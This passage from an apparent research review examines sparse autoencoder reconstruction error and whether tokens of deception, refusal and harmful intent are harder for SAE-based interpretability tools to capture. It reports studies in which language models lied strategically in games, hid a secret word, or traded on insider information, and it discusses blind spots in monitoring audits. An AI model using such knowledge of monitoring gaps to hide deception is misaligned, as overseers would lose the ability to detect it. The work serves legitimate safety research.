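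Another check used activations whose composition was known. Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's own reconstructions as the activations and hid some of its directions to imitate unlearned features. They added Gaussian noise to the activations to imitate dense structure, and to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. The estimates correlated with the amounts of noise as follows:

| Where they added noise | Estimated dense error | Estimated introduced error |
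|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| SAE output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method therefore works when its assumptions hold, but this test makes the introduced error unusually easy to recognise, because random noise in the output is unrelated to the activation and no linear map could predict it. A real SAE's mistakes depend on the activation, so if an SAE always returned 90 percent of a feature's true strength, for example, a linear map could predict the missing 10 percent, and the method would count it as dense.

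### Why the split failed on random data

Engels and colleagues also tried the method on sums of random vectors. They drew 100,000 directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, with about 100 active at a time, and simulated SAEs of different widths by leaving out some directions. They added no noise, so the nonlinear error should have been zero throughout, but it followed a parabola that peaked when the simulated SAE had captured an intermediate number of features.

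A short calculation reproduces this shape. Let $p$ be the share of the variance that the SAE captures. When captured and missing features overlap at random, a linear map can't tell them apart, and its best prediction of the missing part is the fixed fraction $(1-p)$ of the whole activation. Writing $u$ for the missing part and $k$ for the captured part, the nonlinear error is

$$u - (1-p)(u+k) = p\,u - (1-p)\,k$$

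and its share of the variance is $p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2 p = p(1-p)$. This is zero when the SAE captures everything or nothing, and peaks at 0.25 in between.

Overlap alone could therefore produce a nonlinear error that hardly changes with width. By this formula, the nonlinear error at layer 20 would fall only from 0.21 to 0.17 between widths of 16K and 1M, even if all of the error came from unlearned features. The formula, which assumes random activations, implies that only 31 percent of the 16K SAE's error would be linear, whereas the actual share with real activations was about half. Still, some of the nonlinear error probably consists of unlearned features that the map could not separate from learned ones. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that, without separate subspaces, the nonlinear error is only an upper bound on the introduced error.

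### What the parts imply for item parameters

The three parts of the error suggest a hypothesis about why tokens are hard in the item response theory sense. An unlearned feature would give a token a finite difficulty, because a wide enough SAE would learn the feature and reduce the error. Dense and introduced error would put a ceiling on the token's score.

A response matrix with several SAE designs could distinguish the two kinds of ceiling. Dense structure would limit every SAE that uses the same number of directions. Introduced error would limit only SAEs that make the same mistakes, so a different design might do much better. Neither ceiling is necessarily permanent, since Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error fell when SAEs used more directions.

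Researchers could test the hypothesis without training anything new, by estimating each token's floor from its errors at several SAE widths and comparing it with the length of the token's nonlinear error in the narrowest SAE. If nonlinear error causes the floors, floor and length should be strongly correlated across tokens. The existing evidence is weaker, since adding the nonlinear error's size only slightly improved predictions of a wider SAE's error.

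Remedies provide another test, because each one changes a different possible cause. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and identified four separate obstacles to recovering features: the geometry of the features, the allocation of active directions, the coverage of the training data, and the accuracy of the encoder. They recommend changing the suspected obstacle while holding the others fixed. Applied to single tokens, and with width added, this gives the following tests:

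| Change | Likely cause if a token's error falls sharply |
|---|---|
| A wider SAE | A feature too rare for the narrower one |
| Subspaces in place of single directions | A feature with several dimensions |
| A better encoder for the same directions | Poorly chosen directions or strengths |
| More active directions on the token | Too small a budget |
| Training data from the token's domain | Too few similar examples |

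### More width: novel and finer-grained directions

A wider SAE helps most when its extra directions represent something new. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* introduced a procedure called stitching to find out how many do, by moving directions from a wider SAE into a narrower one. A direction is novel if adding it lowers the narrower SAE's error. If the error rises, the direction is a finer-grained version of something the SAE already had, so the same information is now represented twice, and the direction helps only if it replaces the old ones.

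Trying every combination would take too long, so the study classified a direction in its GPT-2 SAEs as novel if its cosine similarity to every direction in the narrower SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 directions in one SAE were novel compared with an SAE of half the width. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the narrower SAE had no close equivalent. The mean squared errors of the two SAEs show what this did to the tokens concerned:

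| Tokens | Width 768 | Width 1,536 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make sure" direction active | 3.29 | 2.52 | 24% |
| "Make sure" direction inactive | 2.70 | 2.23 | 18% |

Tokens with the missing feature were harder for the narrower SAE. When the wider SAE learned the feature, their error fell about 1.4 times as much as that of other tokens on the log scale. The average over all 657 novel directions showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that an unlearned feature can make a token hard without making it permanently hard. Some of the gap remained with the wider SAE, which could be due to other missing features, an error floor or longer activations.

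Across eight GPT-2 SAEs with similar sparsity, each doubling of width reduced the error by less than the one before. Going from 768 to 1,536 directions reduced it by 18 percent, while going from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced it by 6 percent. A finite difficulty can still require an impractically wide SAE. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate from Anthropic researchers that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might take an SAE with a billion directions.

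### Features with more than one dimension

A wider SAE may also use its extra directions to describe common features more finely. Some features seem to need several dimensions. For example, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle in some models' activations. An SAE can approximate a circle by assigning each direction to a short arc, and more directions give shorter arcs and a smaller error.

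Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this would do to scaling. They assume that training divides a fixed number of directions among the features so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = n$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of directions it receives, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains on it. If every feature needed only one direction, SAEs would learn features in order of frequency. But suppose that a curved feature occurs on one token in ten. Reducing its loss by one percentage point is then worth as much as completely learning an equally strong feature that occurs on one token in a thousand.

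The outcome depends on how fast a feature's frequency falls with its rank $i$, as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and how fast the loss on each feature falls with the number of SAE directions $n_i$ assigned to it, as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the SAE's width $n$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so a shrinking share of the directions goes to new features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million directions learned only 3 million features. The error on tokens with rare features would then look nearly flat over any practical range of widths, even though nothing about those features prevented an SAE from learning them.

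Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this regime, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$. They did find, reassuringly, that SAEs stopped adding directions early when the points in the artificial data also varied in distance from the origin.

A token whose own content is multi-dimensional could have a flat curve for a different reason. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a lower bound on the number of directions that such a feature requires. Suppose that the feature has $d$ dimensions and length $t$, and that the SAE can spend only $k$ active directions on it, with $k$ smaller than $d$. Provided that the feature varies in all $d$ dimensions, keeping the error below a small length $\varepsilon$ takes at least

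$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With one active direction, halving the permitted error doubles this minimum for a two-dimensional feature and multiplies it by 16 for a five-dimensional one. Once $k$ reaches $d$, however, $d$ directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction. Such a token would barely respond to width but would improve greatly with a few more active directions, so its slopes for width and L0 should differ sharply.

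Dalili and Mahdavi also built an SAE that selects whole subspaces instead of single directions. In Mistral-7B, they found 77 directions in a standard SAE that responded to the names of months, compared with 8 subspaces in their own. But on GPT-2, with equal budgets, their SAE reconstructed activations less accurately. These results suggest that it organises multi-dimensional features better, but they don't show that such features cause much of the persistent error.

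An SAE's error can also be low when its description is poor. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved structures for age, temperature, colour and other concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use these structures. SAEs represented each curve with an untidy mixture of directions, some covering the whole curve and others each responding to a small part of it.

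### A better encoder

An SAE's encoder computes the strengths of all the directions in one step, which is fast but inexact. Slower methods search for the best sparse set of strengths for each activation separately. If poor encoding causes the introduced error, such a search should reduce the error without changing the learned directions.

Engels and colleagues tried this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B by keeping each SAE's decoder and replacing its encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds directions one at a time and readjusts their strengths. The number of active directions per token stayed the same. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. They suggest that gradient pursuit mainly fixed easy linear errors, such as reconstructions that were too short.

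One could conclude that the directions are at fault and not the encoder. But the definition of nonlinear error allows another reading. Since $e = x - \hat{x}$,

$$e - B^*x = (I - B^*)x - \hat{x}$$

The first term on the right is linear in the activation, so all of the nonlinearity comes from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Choosing a few directions out of thousands is a nonlinear operation, so even the best possible sparse code could leave a nonlinear error of similar size. The result therefore does not clearly distinguish error caused by bad directions from error caused by the limits of sparse coding.

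Other work also suggests that the directions are the main limit for ordinary SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that iterative encoders improve reconstruction but barely change how well BatchTopK codes classify texts. In controlled experiments with known features, applying such an encoder to the SAE's existing directions did not close the gap in the number of features recovered.

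Encoding matters much more when a design restricts the directions heavily. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose directions each have only a few nonzero entries. With seven entries per direction, a step-by-step search increased the recovered share of the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.073 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 for Llama-3.2-1B. Some tokens may also gain much more than the average. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes that the one-step encoder's mistakes are largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy. Tokens with many related features would therefore be the natural place to look for larger gains, but none of these studies appears to have compared encoders token by token.

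Information from elsewhere in the model reduced the nonlinear error more than the better encoder did. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of the preceding layer and of the attention and MLP outputs to predict the error at layer 20. Each predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error and between 6 and 10 percent of the total. At least some of the nonlinear error therefore depends on what the model computed earlier and is not random noise. They also suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel alongside the sparse code. This would be the most direct remedy for the dense part, but they did not test it.

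### More directions for hard tokens

Some tokens need more active directions than their limit allows. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* tested two ways of dividing a fixed total of active directions among tokens. Mutual Choice keeps the strongest matches between tokens and directions across a batch. Feature Choice gives each direction a quota of tokens, with larger quotas for common directions. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, both preserved the model's predictions better than TopK with the same average number of active directions.

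The improvement may not have come from hard tokens. The new SAEs also had fewer directions that never became active, partly because of an extra term in the training loss, and this alone could have improved the average. The study reports the distribution of directions across tokens but not how the error changed on the tokens that received more. Its rule also assumes that the strongest matches matter most, so a token with many weak but important features might not get the extra directions it needs.

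AdaptiveK, a more recent design that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, predicts each input's complexity and sets its number of directions accordingly. This prediction is in effect an estimate of the token's difficulty, so comparing it with difficulties from an item response model would help check both.

Training an SAE with a larger budget of active directions can also make its learned features worse. The survey cites an experiment with 128 artificial features in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4 percent of the features with 20 active directions but only 23.4 percent with 50. Allowing more active directions at inference, with the learned directions fixed, is therefore a better test of whether a token's budget was too small than training a new SAE with a higher L0.

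### Training on one domain or on rare concepts

A token can be hard because the SAE saw too few similar ones in training. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs did at comparable sparsity. Much of the Gemma Scope SAEs' error on medical text therefore came from their training data rather than from the language model's activations.

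The medical SAEs also left less linear error, as expected if they had learned features that the general SAEs lacked. The change in nonlinear error is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear, and they report a higher nonlinear FVU. That FVU is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, so a higher value would mean that the nonlinear error had grown. If so, domain training removed some of the difficulty caused by unlearned features but did not raise the limit on how well SAEs can reconstruct activations.

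Some of the advantage may also come from the format of the text. About 183,000 of the 195,000 training examples came from one collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues gave all the examples the same layout. An SAE trained on them could use fewer directions by learning the layout as well as the medicine. Testing the same SAEs on medical journal articles or doctors' notes would show how much of the advantage carries over.

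Muhamed and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison. They started from 9,200 tokens of physics papers, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web collection, and continued training an existing Gemma-2b SAE on them. As a control, they trained the same SAE further on the whole collection. At equal sparsity, the specialised SAE preserved the language model's predictions better, both on physics papers and on physics questions in a different format. Its directions also covered more of the rare tokens in physics text, many of them technical terms.

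A further experiment changed the loss instead of the data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a few very hard tokens. The tilted loss gives them more weight:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_j}\right)$$

Here $L_j$ is the ordinary SAE loss on token $j$ in a batch of $N$ tokens. The objective is close to the average loss when $t$ is near zero, and it approaches the loss on the worst token as $t$ grows. If two tokens have losses of 1 and 3, setting $t = 2$ gives the harder token 98 percent of the weight. Muhamed and colleagues found that SAEs trained this way detected concepts better and were more interpretable, while preserving the model's predictions about equally well.

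The tilted loss concentrates training on the worst tokens, so it can test whether a token is hard because training neglected it. If the token's error still barely falls, neglect is unlikely to be the reason. The test works best on tokens that also stay hard for a wider SAE and for one trained on their domain. Without that selection, a few tokens with mostly dense error could take up nearly all of the training weight, leaving little for tokens the SAE could still learn.

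## Whether safety-relevant behaviour is over-represented among hard tokens

Muhamed and colleagues designed their specialised SAEs partly for AI safety, because the rare concepts that ordinary training neglects may include signs of deception and other risks. If they are right, tokens on which a model deceives someone, refuses a request or reads a harmful request should be unusually common among hard tokens. This hypothesis combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

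| Claim | What it means | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher error | SAEs reconstruct safety-relevant tokens worse than similar tokens, and still do as they get wider | Errors on single tokens from many SAEs |
| Lost information | The error on these tokens contains the information that makes them safety-relevant | A classifier trained on reconstructions and another trained on the original activations |
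| Missed behaviour | A reviewer who relies on the SAE fails to notice the behaviour | Reviewers working on cases with known answers |

Suppose that an activation has a squared length of 100, and that a component with a squared length of 1 encodes that the current statement is a lie. An SAE that loses only this component has a relative error of 0.01, which would make the token one of the easiest, even though the reconstruction has lost all the information about the lie. Another SAE might lose 40 of the other 99 units, for a relative error of 0.4, and keep the component that encodes the lie. A reviewer could miss the lie even if the SAE lost nothing, because nobody had labelled the right direction or because the SAE reconstructs well with the wrong directions, as in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. The reviewer could also catch the lie without the SAE, by reading the conversation.

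### Reasons for and against expecting higher error

The main reason to expect higher error on safety-relevant tokens is that lies to users and dangerous requests are rare in the text SAEs usually train on. Muhamed and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a very wide SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places, such as coffee shops and street intersections. A particular way of deceiving a user could be just as rare. But a wide enough SAE would reconstruct tokens that are hard only because they are rare.

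The SAEs may also have been trained on the wrong kind of text. Refusals happen in conversations, but Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that the original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on general text formatted as user prompts. The training data included none of the chat models' own replies.

Another reason is that safety concepts tend to be abstract. The same intention to deceive can appear in a sales pitch, a game or a report on a failed test, with no words in common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied a similarly abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. Classifiers on the residual stream outperformed SAE features.

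On the other hand, web text contains plenty of discussion of bombs, fraud and terrorism, so even an SAE that never saw a chat should have directions for these topics. Refusals tend to follow a few stock phrases, and the markers that separate turns are the same in every conversation. Lies often look ordinary too. A false "I have finished the task" has the same words as a true one, and most of its activation may consist of the same features. Refusals could therefore be easier than average to reconstruct, lies about average and elaborate harmful prompts harder, so it makes sense to test these behaviours separately.

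### The enrichment test

Safety datasets usually label whole prompts or replies, but the items here are tokens. A researcher therefore has to decide which tokens count as safety-relevant, preferably before looking at any errors.

| Behaviour | Tokens to label | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | The end of the user's message, including the marker that closes the turn | The same harmful text inside a harmless request |
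| Refusal | The start of a reply that refuses | The start of a reply that complies with a similar request |
| Deception | The false statement | An honest answer to the same question |

Smith and colleagues built comparisons of the first type by, for example, asking a model how many words a harmful text contains. The text is unchanged but the user no longer wants the model to act on it, so a difference between the two versions is less likely to come from vocabulary. They also found that a classifier that used only the marker at the end of the user's turn did about as well as one that used the strongest signal from anywhere in the prompt. The model apparently collects information about intent at that marker, so a study that excludes special tokens would omit one of the most important items.

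Each labelled token needs several control tokens with a similar activation norm, position and frequency, and the same role in the chat format. For example, the controls for an end-of-turn marker should be other end-of-turn markers. Matching on the norm can remove part of a real effect if harmful content itself increases the norm, so the study should report results with and without norm matching.

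The enrichment ratio compares how often labelled tokens and controls fall among the hardest tokens:

$$R_q = \frac{P(\text{hardest } q \mid \text{labelled})}{P(\text{hardest } q \mid \text{control})}$$

Here $q$ is the share of all tokens that count as hard, such as 5 percent. Without controls, the denominator is approximately $q$ itself.

In an invented sample of a million tokens, 1,000 are safety-relevant, and 200 of those are among the hardest 5 percent of all tokens. The hardest 5 percent therefore contains 20 percent of the safety-relevant tokens, four times what chance would give. Yet only 0.4 percent of the 50,000 hard tokens are safety-relevant. Someone searching for misconduct by reading hard tokens would read about 250 for each relevant one. That is better than the 1,000 a random search would take, but difficulty is still a very poor detector of misconduct. The 20 percent figure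 is more useful for judging an audit, because it is the share of safety-relevant tokens on which the tool performs worst.

Controls could shrink the effect considerably. If 12 percent of the matched controls were also among the hardest tokens, the ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.7, and most of the apparent enrichment would come from properties such as position and format. The effective sample is also smaller than the 1,000 labelled tokens. If they came in groups of 20 from 50 conversations, with a correlation of 0.3 within each conversation in whether tokens were hard, they would be worth about 150 independent tokens, and the 95 percent interval for the uncontrolled ratio would run from roughly 2.7 to 5.3.

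To test whether the difficulty persists, the researcher should calculate the ratio separately for tokens with high error at the reference SAE, tokens with flat slopes and tokens with high floors. If safety-relevant behaviour is over-represented only in the first group, that would suggest a wider SAE could solve the problem.

### Evidence that the error is higher

No published study appears to have run this test. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, come closest, with a study of how SAEs respond to text unlike the language model's training data. They combined an SAE's error and its active directions in an "energy score":

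$$F(x) = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the strength of direction $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which it is active. A direction active on 1 percent of examples adds about 4.6 for each unit of strength, while one active on half of them adds nothing. The score is therefore high when the SAE reconstructs the input poorly or when rarely active directions are strong.

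The first experiment used a small language model trained on simple stories without spelling mistakes. Adding typos to half the words raised the average score at layer 6 from 527.9 to 568.7, and SAEs with three other random seeds gave nearly identical results. In Llama-3.1-8B, typos in 80 percent of the words raised the average score from 771.8 to 858.9. These averages combine the error with the contribution of unusual directions, so they don't show how much harder the text became to reconstruct.

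Suresh and colleagues then gave Llama-3.1-8B 9,938 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They picked the 100 SAE directions that correlated most strongly with a jailbreak's success. At the last token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of these directions and unsuccessful ones 5.3. Some gap was expected because of how they chose the directions, but successful jailbreaks also activated more directions overall. An SAE that uses more directions on a token may reconstruct it better, so this isn't evidence of higher error. The comparison also leaves out ordinary conversations, so it can't show whether jailbreaks in general are unusual.

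A comparison of training data gives more direct evidence on error. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one on the Pile, which they treat as web text, and the other on real conversations with chatbots.

| Training data | Variance unexplained on chats | Variance unexplained on web text |
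|---|---|---|
| Chats | 18.8% | 25.9% |
| Web text | 24.6% | 19.2% |

On chats, the web-trained SAE left about 30 percent more variance unexplained than the chat-trained one, even though it used more directions per token (75 against 57). The chat-trained SAE had a similar disadvantage on web text. Tokens in chats would therefore tend to be harder for web-trained SAEs, whether or not they are safety-relevant. Comparing safety-relevant tokens with control tokens from the same chats would remove this effect.

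### Evidence that the error carries the information

Kissane and colleagues also examined refusal itself. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. They estimated this refusal direction $r$ from 64 pairs of instructions, by subtracting the average activation on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. Since every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, the refusal direction splits in the same way:

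$$r = \hat{r} + r_e$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the difference between the average reconstructions and $r_e$ is the difference between the average errors. The ratio $\|r_e\|^2/\|r\|^2$, which they report as relative mean squared error, therefore directly measures how much of the refusal direction goes into the error. It was clearly higher for the web-trained SAE, which also needed more than 32 of its learned directions to approximate $r$ better than a single direction from the chat-trained SAE did.

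The web-trained SAE's closest match to the refusal direction responded to words like "bomb" and "terrorists", while the chat-trained SAE had a direction that responded at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web-trained SAE therefore captured the common topic of harm well but missed the rarer event of someone asking a chatbot for help with it. Training on the right domain helped, as it did for medical text, and the choice of data mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats recovered the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. These results come from one small language model, with one SAE for each combination of model and data.

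In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested a larger model, training linear probes to recognise harmful intent from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks the probes had never seen. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

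On the original activations, the probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe trained on Gemma Scope reconstructions scored 0.048 lower, so it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of about one in 1,000. Training the SAE further on chats reduced the gap to 0.039. On new prompts from familiar datasets, the gap was only about 0.002. The reconstructions therefore kept enough information to recognise familiar kinds of harmful prompt, but lost some that the probe needed for unfamiliar ones. This is the best evidence that an SAE's error contains safety-relevant information, although most of the information survived.

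However, the experiment had no ordinary concept for comparison. If a probe for sport or grammar loses as much, the loss is not specific to harmful intent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, suggest that this may be the case. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, most of them unrelated to safety, such as whether a headline was on the front page or an address is in Manhattan. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. They selected an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly when SAE probes were included. SAE probes did not help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either, and they often generalised worse than ordinary probes when the style or language of the text changed.

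These SAE probes used at most 128 of the SAE's directions instead of the full reconstruction, so some of their disadvantage may come from this selection rather than from information lost in the reconstruction error. But SAE methods evidently do poorly on ordinary concepts too. The SAE's width made little difference to the probes, while a higher L0, meaning more active directions, helped. If the same holds for the information that safety probes need, raising L0 would recover more of it than widening the SAE.

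The losses look smaller for deception. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes on Gemma-2-27B's original activations with probes on SAE features from the same layer, using four kinds of lie. They trained some probes on a separate collection of lies and others on half of the dataset in question. The table shows the AUROC of each.

| What the model lied about | Separate lies: original | Separate lies: SAE | Same dataset: original | Same dataset: SAE |
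|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trait of its own, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to questions on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Most of the probes trained on separate lies scored close to chance or below it on the original activations, so their similar scores with SAE features are weak evidence about what the SAE lost. The probes trained on the same dataset are more informative, and their scores fell by at most 0.03 with SAE features. But these probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, with "No" already filled in as the answer. The small drop therefore suggests that the SAE preserves information about a past lie at the follow-up, but the probes did not test whether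 it does so on the tokens of the lie itself.

Suresh and colleagues' jailbreak defence is also evidence that SAE features retain a lot of useful information. They fine-tuned the language model to move its SAE features on successful jailbreaks towards the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the success rate fell from 46 to 7 percent, with no increase in refusals of harmless requests. If the difference between successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks lay mostly in the SAE's reconstruction error, matching the features should have had much less effect.

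### Evidence that reviewers would miss the behaviour

Reviewers usually search an SAE's features by their labels, which a language model writes from examples of text that activates each feature. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found these labels of little use. The researchers put 38 models into the middle of a social deduction game where telling the truth about their role would probably make them lose. All 38 lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials. In the Gemma Scope SAE, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only a secrecy feature was reliably active. Strengthening or weakening more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B didn't stop it from lying, whereas the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas.

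In a second experiment, by contrast, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited insider trading, and found that the overall pattern of SAE features, ignoring their labels, separated the cases where it traded from those where it refused. The features therefore contained the information, but a reviewer relying on deception labels might still have missed it. The separation also appeared in an SAE for a smaller model than the one whose responses they classified, so it may partly reflect differences in how the prompts were worded. Neither experiment measured reconstruction error, so neither can show whether the missed lies fell on hard tokens.

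Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had more success with a simpler task. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They traced the transcoder features behind the answers by hand and found 112 that seemed related to deception. Steering the ten most frequent ones downwards made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it.

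Two details weaken this result. Lim and colleagues kept only features that changed an answer when steered, and steering the ten features upwards also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it, so such strong steering may work partly by disrupting the model. Keeping a secret on instruction is also different from lying to win. The feature that DeLeeuw and colleagues saw reliably was for secrecy too, so both studies may be evidence that tools represent secrecy well and strategic lying badly.

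In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to build attribution graphs, which trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a rough indication of how often detailed explanations succeed. The graphs also include error nodes, which represent what the transcoder misses. These nodes can't be interpreted, but they show how incomplete each explanation is.

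The figure of a quarter is a share of prompts, based on the researchers' judgement, and isn't broken down by type of prompt. The share could be higher or lower for deception than for arithmetic. Besides reconstruction error, an explanation could also fail because the graphs copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them. A more precise score would be the share of influence on the answer that passes through error nodes. Researchers could compute this score for every prompt, treating several transcoders as respondents, and run the enrichment test on prompts instead of tokens.

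These studies also do not show how useful an SAE is to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be weak at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Smith and colleagues discovered a flaw in an early version of their dataset by inspecting SAE features. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, which would probably have inflated their probes' scores. To test an SAE's value for discovery, researchers would have to plant an unexpected behaviour in a model and measure how often reviewers find it with and without the SAE.

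*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task study, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks that matter. If so, even a large enrichment ratio would be only weak evidence that reviewers miss more on hard tokens, and someone would have to measure how much reviewers miss directly.

### Hard for models or hard for tools

Researchers have already applied item response theory to AI safety, but with language models as the respondents. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave the prompts of eight safety benchmarks to 192 models. They removed prompts that had no usable answers or the same result for every model, which left 5,067 of 5,255. They then fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, counting a safe or truthful response as a pass.

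The results did not support a single "safety" ability. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation in the models' abilities, while three, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Models that did well on benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on one that tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. This supports labelling refusal, deception and harmful intent separately in a study of tokens, because a single "safety-relevant" label could average together opposite effects.

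The study also shows that discrimination estimates can be unreliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two equal groups and picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one group. In the other group, these prompts kept only 28 percent of that discrimination on one benchmark and 38 percent on another. Adding prior distributions raised the figures to 68 and 76 percent. A study with only a dozen SAEs would need such priors even more.

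A prompt that is difficult for models in this sense can still be easy for an SAE. The prompt's difficulty is how strict or truthful a model must be to respond well, whereas a token's difficulty is how able an SAE must be to reconstruct one model's activation. The following examples are guesses about what might fall into each combination of prompt difficulty and token difficulty.

| | Easy for SAEs | Hard for SAEs |
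|---|---|---|
| Easy for models | A blunt request for bomb-making instructions | The same request in a rare dialect, which models still refuse |
| Hard for models | A harmful request in everyday words that sounds innocent | A long jailbreak in an unusual format that often works |

The last combination is the most worrying, because the model is likely to misbehave and the tool is likely to explain its behaviour badly. To find out how common this combination is, researchers could run SAEs on the benchmark prompts and correlate each prompt's difficulty for models with the average difficulty of its tokens for SAEs. They should include the prompts that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed because every model had the same result, since SAEs may still differ on them.

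### Reporting an audit's coverage by difficulty

An audit that uses an SAE could report its results for several bands of token difficulty instead of as one average. The auditors would estimate each token's difficulty from other SAEs for the same layer, because if they used the error of the SAE under audit, that SAE would do badly in the hardest band by definition. They would also need planted cases, in which someone has deliberately made the model misbehave, so that they know how many there are to find. The audit report described here is invented, and it extends the earlier sample of a million tokens.

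| Difficulty | All tokens | Safety-relevant tokens | Average relative error | Planted cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50% | 500,000 | 250 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Next 30% | 300,000 | 300 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Next 15% | 150,000 | 250 | 0.35 | 75% |
| Hardest 5% | 50,000 | 200 | 0.60 | 40% |

The average error over all tokens is 0.19. If safety-relevant tokens have the same error as other tokens in their band, their average is 0.29, because a larger share of them are in the harder bands. The detection rate is 88 percent when the bands are weighted by all tokens and 78 percent when they are weighted by safety-relevant tokens. The second figure is the better estimate of how much misconduct the reviewers would find.

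Each detection rate needs an uncertainty range based on the number of separate conversations. An auditor could also use another method where the SAE is weakest. Linear probes on the original activations take little compute, and they detected harmful intent almost perfectly in Smith and colleagues' tests. But a probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour, so it can't cover unanticipated behaviours. For those, the auditor should report the hardest band as largely unexamined.
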